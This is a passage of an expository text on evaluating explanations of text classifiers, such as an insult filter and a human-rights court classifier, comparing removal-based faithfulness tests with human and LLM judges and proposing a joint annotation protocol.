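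With more than two classes, how much contrastive attributions differ from ordinary ones depends on the model. On the biographies, the correlation between the two was about 0.9 for RoBERTa but between 0.38 and 0.62 for T5, a model that writes its answer as text. Contrast could therefore be useful for a class such as "neutral", which has both "positive" and "negative" as alternatives. One of the sentiment datasets includes neutral sentences, but it has no human rationales for them, on the grounds that they contain no evidence to mark.

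Annotators agreed least about physicians, whether or not the question asked for a contrast. Only half of the physicians' biographies contained "medical" or "medicine", while all the dentists' biographies contained words such as "dental". One possible reason for the low agreement is that readers recognise a physician partly by the absence of any specialty, and different readers mark different words when they can't mark an absence.

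### When finding nothing is evidence

Whatever the explanation, a filter's prediction of "no attack" is justified only if the search was complete. The benchmark *When Absence Is Evidence* (August 2026) tests whether language models apply this rule. One of its questions is whether any paper at a conference had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model is given a list of titles that don't contain the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 search results, or the complete index of only the main track, the answer is unknown.

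The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair have the same question and facts and differ only in the description of what the evidence covers. The table shows how often three fairly small models made each kind of mistake, in percent. The longer prompt states the rule and asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Short prompt: unjustified "no" / unnecessary "unknown" | Longer prompt: unjustified "no" / unnecessary "unknown" |
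|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 / 22 | 28 / 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 / 12 | 12 / 8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76 / 1 | 25 / 5 |

The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete. In the four main prompting conditions, they correctly answered "unknown" in at most 28 percent of these cases. When the models had to write down what the question and the evidence covered before answering, their mistakes most often began with the description of the evidence. Larger models may do better, but a sentence such as "This comment contains no attack" does not prove that the model considered whether it had seen everything.

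An explanation of a negative prediction should state what the classifier was looking for and how much of the text it processed, which is easy to check. BERT, for example, can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and software often cuts off the rest. If an insult comes after the cut, "no attack" is true only of the part that the classifier received.

The filter received all of "You are an id1ot" and still missed the insult. A complete search has to cover every kind of attack as well as every word. Software can verify that the filter received every word, but a person has to look for the kinds of attack that the filter doesn't recognise.

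### What to ask annotators

Only the whole comment can justify the label "no attack", because a single missed attack would make the label wrong. Annotators should therefore read the whole comment and look for attacks instead of marking support for the label. They should also mark any passage that could be mistaken for an attack and explain why it isn't one.

| Comment passed by the filter | What an annotator might mark | What a good explanation would show |
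|---|---|---|
| "Makes sense. Have a good one" | Nothing | Nothing found in the whole comment |
| "You are not an idiot" | "idiot", harmless because of "not" | "idiot" and "not" |
| "You are an id1ot" | "id1ot", an attack | "id1ot", as a possible miss |

In this task, an empty human rationale counts as a result because it means an annotator searched the comment and found nothing. Researchers can also use the annotations to measure how often an explanation directs a moderator to a missed attack, which tests the explanation's usefulness rather than its faithfulness.

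Annotators should do this before they see the filter's prediction or its explanation. Those who know the filter passed a comment may read it less carefully, and those who see a suspicious word highlighted may stop looking for others. Mixing passed comments with flagged ones would help hide the prediction.

An annotator who marks nothing is also making a negative claim, and its reliability depends on how thoroughly they searched. In Carton and colleagues' data, the average student marked some part of only 69 percent of the attacks that a majority of the other students had marked. Some of these omissions reflect disagreement about what counts as an attack, but one annotator's failure to mark anything is still weak evidence that a text contains no attack.

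Researchers can estimate how much annotators overlook by adding known attacks to some comments. If annotators find 45 of 50 planted attacks, their detection rate is 90 percent. If they also find 18 real attacks, the best estimate of the number of real attacks is 18 / 0.9 = 20. This assumes planted attacks are as hard to spot as real ones. Attacks that a filter missed may be unusually subtle, in which case the true number would be higher.

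The sample also has to be large enough. In the earlier example, a filter passed 908 comments, of which 18 contained attacks. A random sample of 100 of those comments would have about a one in eight chance of containing no attacks, so even perfect annotators could find nothing wrong with a filter that misses a fifth of all attacks.

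## Do automatic tests and human judges agree, and how can they be combined?

Removal tests and human judges usually agree that random highlights are bad, but they agree much less about real explanations. Nguyen found only weak correlations between a highlight's removal score and how well people could guess the model's prediction from the highlight. Carton and colleagues found that the words people mark often score poorly on removal tests. The clearest disagreement so far comes from law, where an explanation should give reasons a lawyer would accept.

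### An expert reads the highlights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated someone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the Court found a violation in a case, and then asked whether the classifier's highlights made sense to a legal expert.

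Namazov and colleagues first had to correct the negative class, the cases without a violation. An earlier dataset listed 3,549 such cases for training, but only 652 were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible complaints, which the Court rejects without deciding whether anyone's rights were violated. A classifier trained on these labels learns to count unexamined complaints as cases without a violation. Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset and used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. Their classifier, a version of BERT for legal texts, reached an F1 score of 0.77.

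The comparison covered two ways of extracting highlights, MaRC and ISR. MaRC learns a mask that keeps or hides each word. It aims for visible words that are few, form connected passages and preserve the prediction, and for hidden words that don't preserve it. ISR scores the words in seven ways, including LIME, attention and random scores. For each case, it keeps the highlight that changes the output most when masked.

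The table shows sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both normalised by the output for an empty text. The last two columns show the classifier's F1 score when it receives only the highlight (higher is better) and when it receives only the rest of the text (lower is better).

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, highlight only | F1, highlight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
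| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

MaRC scores far better than the other methods in the first two columns, partly because it searches for masks that do well on much the same tests. ISR selects for large changes after masking, which would explain why it beats most methods on comprehensiveness but barely beats random scores on sufficiency. In the last two columns, attention and LIME come first. Removing words and retraining the classifier produced another ranking, with attention first and ISR ahead of MaRC. That test masks the same share of words for every method, whereas the highlights in the table differ in length.

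For the human evaluation, a legal expert (Expert A) read the facts of ten cases and marked the passages that supported the outcome. Expert A knew that the Court had found a violation and which article it concerned. A second expert (Expert B) then read the highlights from Expert A, MaRC and ISR without the surrounding text. For each set, Expert B judged whether the highlights supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. Expert B answered no to both questions for MaRC's highlights in seven of the ten cases and for ISR's in nine.

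Many highlights were fragments such as "stated that, based" or a date cut in half. For a Russian case about a flat, ISR produced 25 of them, and Expert B called them "random words". Expert A had marked whole passages, which Expert B found far more sufficient although they contained fewer words than MaRC's highlights. In an earlier round with five other cases, experts judged each highlight separately and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 highlights and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome at all.

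The study shows that an explanation can do well on removal tests and still be useless to a lawyer. It doesn't show whether MaRC's highlights were faithful. The classifier may have relied on stray words and paragraph numbers, in which case the highlights are faithful and the classifier is bad. Or MaRC may have found fragments that make the classifier confident because they are so unlike its training texts. Hase and colleagues had found that searching for high scores exploits this weakness in ordinary models.

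Ten cases are also too few to show that Expert B found MaRC's highlights better than ISR's. The 95 percent interval for a failure rate of seven in ten runs from about 40 to 89 percent, and for nine in ten from 60 to 98 percent. Expert B saw no random highlights for comparison, and could probably tell which highlights came from a person, because in the published examples Expert A's passages have capital letters and normal punctuation, while the others are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation.

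All ten cases were violations, so nobody judged an explanation of a negative outcome. Experts could have done so, because the Court also gives reasons when it finds no violation. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish case about a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction because checking large numbers of them would have unreasonably burdened prison staff. An expert could check whether a highlight contains the facts behind such a reason, which is easier than judging a highlight on "Makes sense. Have a good one".

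### Larger comparisons

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared nine attribution methods on a much larger scale. They used three datasets (sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets) and three kinds of model (BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network), with random scores as a baseline. They measured five properties:

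- agreement with human rationales
- faithfulness, measured by how quickly the model's performance falls as one masks more of the highest-scoring words
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- whether two copies of a model that process a text similarly also get similar scores for it
- whether two texts that a model processes similarly get similar scores

The same methods often did well on both human agreement and faithfulness. Methods that use the overall size of a word's gradient did well on both, while averaged gradients were among the worst overall, as they were in the tests with planted tokens.

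Faithfulness and agreement with people differed more between models. Seven of the nine methods had their best faithfulness scores on the convolutional network, but agreement with people was highest on BERT. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that the two properties are separate and that one should not stand in for the other. Edin and colleagues later showed that the range of attainable removal scores differs between models, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

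The study also shows the danger of combining properties into one number. Atanasova and colleagues rescaled each of the five properties to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. For BERT on film reviews, random scores got an average of 0.52, higher than four of the nine real methods.

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, explanations that are plausible from the start. The study used 128,649 pathology reports and 99,125 passages that specialists had marked as evidence for where a cancer began. On average, a passage had 14 words and covered about 4 percent of the report.

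A classifier trained on full reports reached 88.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 80.1 percent when trained only on the passages that specialists had marked as evidence, and 88.1 percent when trained on the reports without those passages. Removing the marked passages made almost no difference, presumably because the rest of the report usually contained enough information about the diagnosis. The lower accuracy from training on the passages alone is harder to interpret, because that classifier was tested on full reports and the mismatch could explain part of the loss.

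The passages also had low comprehensiveness. For more common cancers, sufficiency was higher and comprehensiveness lower, which Metzner and colleagues attribute mainly to the classifier's greater confidence on common classes rather than to the quality of the passages. They also tried using sufficiency to discard poor passages before training. With one classifier, this raised the average F1 score across cancer sites from 0.571 to 0.586 or 0.580, depending on the cut-off. With another, the score rose from 0.617 to 0.620 with one cut-off and fell to 0.610 with the other. These results suggest that removal scores are a poor way to judge whether a specialist has marked good evidence.

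This study also left out cases where a report lacked the relevant information. Specialists could write a comment in those cases instead of marking a passage, but Metzner and colleagues used only the marked passages.

### What each combination means

The results of a removal test and a human judgment can combine in four ways, and each combination calls for a different response. The table applies when the removal result is either clearly different from or clearly similar to the result for a random highlight of the same size.

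| | People accept the highlight | People reject the highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it matters | The model probably used a good reason | The model probably used a bad reason, or people overlooked a good one |
| Removing it hardly matters | The highlight may be misleading, or other words may be enough for the prediction | The explanation is probably worthless, or there was nothing to mark |

The top right cell contains explanations such as a highlight on "horror" for a negative film review. A developer should keep the explanation and examine the model, because switching to another attribution method with better-looking highlights would hide the fault in the model.

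The bottom left cell is the most dangerous for users. Suppose a filter flags "YOU ARE AN IDIOT" because of the capital letters, but the explanation highlights "idiot". A moderator would agree with the highlight and have no reason to suspect that the filter also flags friendly comments in capitals. The specialists' passages in the pathology reports belong in the same cell, but harmlessly, because the rest of the report was enough for the diagnosis. One can distinguish the two situations by giving the model only the highlighted words. If the model's confidence stays high, and would be low for an empty text, those words are probably one of several sufficient reasons for the prediction.

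For negative predictions, both entries in the bottom row are normal, because removing words from a harmless comment hardly ever matters.

### Can language models replace the human judges?

Human judges are more expensive than automatic tests. Namazov and colleagues put the cost of their expert annotation at thousands of euros and tested whether LLMs could take over Expert B's task. They used three open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral and Gemma-2-27B. The highest agreement with Expert B was Llama's on sufficiency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71). On whether the highlights supported a violation, Llama's kappa was 0.29 and Gemma's was −0.23. Showing the models examples of Expert B's judgments didn't reliably help.

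The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. With one version of the examples, the kappa between Mixtral and Gemma was 0.87 for sufficiency, while their agreement with Expert B was about 0.2. Models could also give the same answer as the expert for a different reason. For the Russian case, all three models agreed with Expert B that the highlights gave no support. Expert B thought the highlights made no sense, but Gemma at first read them as a coherent account of a property dispute that had nothing to do with private or family life.

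Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern with much stronger judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The judges and three senior law students rated written legal arguments, rather than highlights, that another model had produced about 22 cases on freedom of expression. The judges agreed with each other on how thorough the reasoning was at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, but their correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33.

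Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but not valid. The conclusion about validity needs qualifying, because the students' alpha was just 0.09, which makes their average a noisy standard. If alpha is a fair measure of one student's reliability, even a perfect judge would correlate with the average of three students at only about 0.5. The judges also ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students. LLM judges may therefore be good enough to compare systems over many texts, but not to assess a single text.

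The most favourable result comes from *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 rated explanations of models for tabular data. GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of human participants, but its ratings of faithfulness were almost unrelated to the results of a removal test (correlation −0.13).

This is not surprising, since the judge never ran the model. Its prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, so its ratings could draw on information about them in its training data. The explanation method accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. The judge also rated explanations of logistic regression, a simple and well-understood model, as the most faithful. A high rating may therefore reflect a method's reputation. LLM judges could serve as additional raters of plausibility once researchers have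 checked their ratings against people's on the same task, but they can't replace a removal test.

### A joint protocol

The following protocol combines automatic tests with human judgments for an attack filter. It is designed to avoid the weaknesses of the studies above, and most of it would also work for legal or medical texts.

1. Before looking at any results, fix the model, the attribution method, the rule for turning scores into highlights and the way of removing words.
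2. Sample the same number of comments from each of four groups: attacks that the filter flagged, harmless comments that it flagged, harmless comments that it passed, and attacks that it passed.
3. For each comment, create a random highlight with the same number of passages of the same length as the real one. If the method marks nothing, keep the empty highlight.
4. Run the removal tests on both highlights, then repeat them with another way of removing words. Record the filter's probabilities for the full comment and for an empty one.
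5. Ask one group of annotators to read the full comments, without predictions or highlights, and mark every attack and every passage that someone could mistake for one.
6. Ask other annotators to judge the highlights. They know which label the filter predicted, but not whether it was correct or whether the highlight is real or random. They first decide from the highlight alone whether it supports the label. Then they read the whole comment and mark any important evidence that the highlight missed.
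7. Report each group separately, with the agreement between annotators and a confidence interval for every result.
8. Report the removal scores and the human judgments side by side, and never average them.

The second step matters because people may apply a different standard to each class. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), evaluators rated explanations of why a law did or didn't apply to a case, but only for correct predictions. On one of the two datasets, explanations of negative predictions got almost perfect scores, considerably better than those of positive ones. The study stressed that positive explanations in particular had to include specific details of the case, and a general statement that a law is irrelevant is much easier to write. Combining the classes would have made the explanations of positive predictions look better than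 they were.

Finding enough missed attacks takes the most work. If about 2 percent of the passed comments are attacks, as in the earlier example, annotators would have to read about 2,500 passed comments to find 50 missed attacks. A developer who can't get that many comments read should report a smaller group with a wide interval rather than leave the group out.

For the sixth step, researchers can adapt Namazov and colleagues' guidelines, which four legal experts revised over twelve pilot cases. The guidelines separate support from sufficiency, since a highlight can support a conclusion without being enough to establish it. Annotators judge each highlight as written, although they may look up what a pronoun refers to, and they record how confident they are. Real and random highlights need identical formatting, and whole words and sentences are easier to judge than fragments. If the software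 extends a highlight to complete a sentence, the removal test has to use the extended version too.

Agreement needs more than one number, particularly for negative predictions. Suppose that two annotators each report missed evidence in 5 of 100 comments and agree on only one of them. They give the same answer for 92 comments, but chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so Cohen's kappa is

(0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

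The annotators agree on nearly all the comments with nothing to find, but hardly ever on where something is missing. Similarly, Raina and colleagues' law students agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a step of the legal argument was present, but their kappa was 0.14. Reporting percent agreement, kappa and how often annotators gave each answer lets readers see why the two measures differ.

One can compute the intervals by repeatedly resampling the comments with replacement and recalculating the results each time. Each draw should take a whole comment, because the real and random highlights of the same comment are not independent.

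### An invented result

Suppose a developer follows this protocol with 50 comments in each group and gets the results below. The removal score is comprehensiveness. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the real highlight first, then the random one.

| Group | Removal score | Judged to support the label | Real highlight missed important evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, flagged | 0.61 / 0.08 | 84% / 10% | 16% |
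| Harmless, flagged | 0.55 / 0.09 | 24% / 6% | 64% |
| Harmless, passed | 0.01 / 0.01 | 90% / 88% | 12% |
| Attack, passed | 0.01 / 0.01 | 30% / 28% | 94% |

For correctly flagged attacks, the highlights do well on both measures. With 50 comments, the interval for 84 percent is about 71 to 92 percent, far above the interval of 4 to 21 percent for random highlights.

For harmless comments that the filter flagged, the removal score is almost as high, but people usually reject the highlights. We should expect this from a faithful explanation of a mistake, which might highlight "idiot" in "You are not an idiot" and leave out "not". Averaging the two measures would lower the attribution method's score for revealing the filter's mistake.

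For harmless comments that the filter passed, support was 90 percent for the attribution's highlights and 88 percent for random ones, so the support question is as uninformative about the attribution as the removal score. For the missed attacks, support fell to 30 percent, but random highlights got almost the same result, so the fall reflects the comments and not the attribution. The last column is more useful because it shows that the highlights omitted something important in 94 percent of the missed attacks, so a moderator couldn't rely on them to find the filter's mistakes.

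Combining the groups would be misleading. In the earlier example, 1,000 comments contained 72 correctly flagged attacks, 20 wrongly flagged comments, 890 correctly passed comments and 18 missed attacks. Weighted by these numbers, the average removal score is 0.06 and the average support is 87 percent, so a reader would conclude that the explanations are convincing but unfaithful. For the flagged comments, where the removal test is informative, the explanations are faithful, and whether they are convincing depends on whether the filter was right.

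### What a toolkit can automate

Software can run much of the fourth step. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a free Python toolkit for transformer-based text classifiers. It calculates attributions with eight methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of Shapley values. It measures faithfulness by removing or partly erasing words, and complexity by how evenly the attribution scores are spread over the text. If human rationales are available, it also calculates token F1, IoU F1 and AUPRC. A language model can describe the results in plain sentences.

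The toolkit does not automate choosing the sample, producing the human rationales or judging whether a highlight is a good reason. It includes three annotated datasets, but users have to supply their own annotations for other texts. One of the three, HateXplain, has no rationales for normal posts. In a study with 20 participants, Dhaini and colleagues measured how easy the toolkit was to use, so the results are not evidence about the quality of the explanations.

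Someone also has to interpret conflicting results. Dhaini and colleagues tested the eight methods on long film reviews and named DeepLIFT the most faithful, particularly on the two measures that partly erase words. But in their table, plain gradients score best on both, with a soft comprehensiveness of 0.251 against 0.095 for DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT is best on a third faithfulness measure, on which plain gradients come last, and LIME is best on a fourth. The methods differed little in plausibility, with token F1 between 0.29 and 0.32. The comparison includes no random scores, so one can't tell whether any of these values is good.

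### Withholding poor explanations

Human judgments could also be useful after an evaluation is finished. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) proposed training software to predict how people would judge an explanation, but warned that the software might learn superficial patterns instead. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) use such predictions to decide when a model should withhold its output.

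The REX system calculates a quality score φ from the attribution scores and measurements of their faithfulness and stability. If φ is below a threshold τ, REX withholds both the prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person. Raising τ means showing fewer poor explanations but giving people more work. In simulated experiments with REX, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. Requiring all three is better than averaging them, because in an average, high plausibility could make up for low faithfulness.

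To test REX on real judgments, Stradiotti and colleagues used a model that predicts whether a shot in football will result in a goal. They collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations from people who knew the sport. Given one good and one poor explanation, REX ranked the good one higher 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A rule based on the model's confidence did so 46 percent of the time, so confident predictions did not indicate good explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues had excluded explanations on which the raters disagreed. REX would probably do worse on those, and nobody has shown that it works for text.

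If REX worked for an attack filter, it would probably withhold many highlights that people find strange. That would protect a moderator from a doubtful prediction, but the developer should still see those highlights because some of them reveal faults in the filter.

Comments that the filter passes are a bigger problem. If raters consider an empty highlight a poor explanation, REX would send nearly all passed comments to a moderator, which defeats the purpose of the filter. If they consider it a good explanation, REX would let missed attacks through along with the harmless comments. Training REX on whether annotators found an attack in the full comment would avoid both outcomes, but REX would then have to recognise attacks itself, which makes it a second filter.
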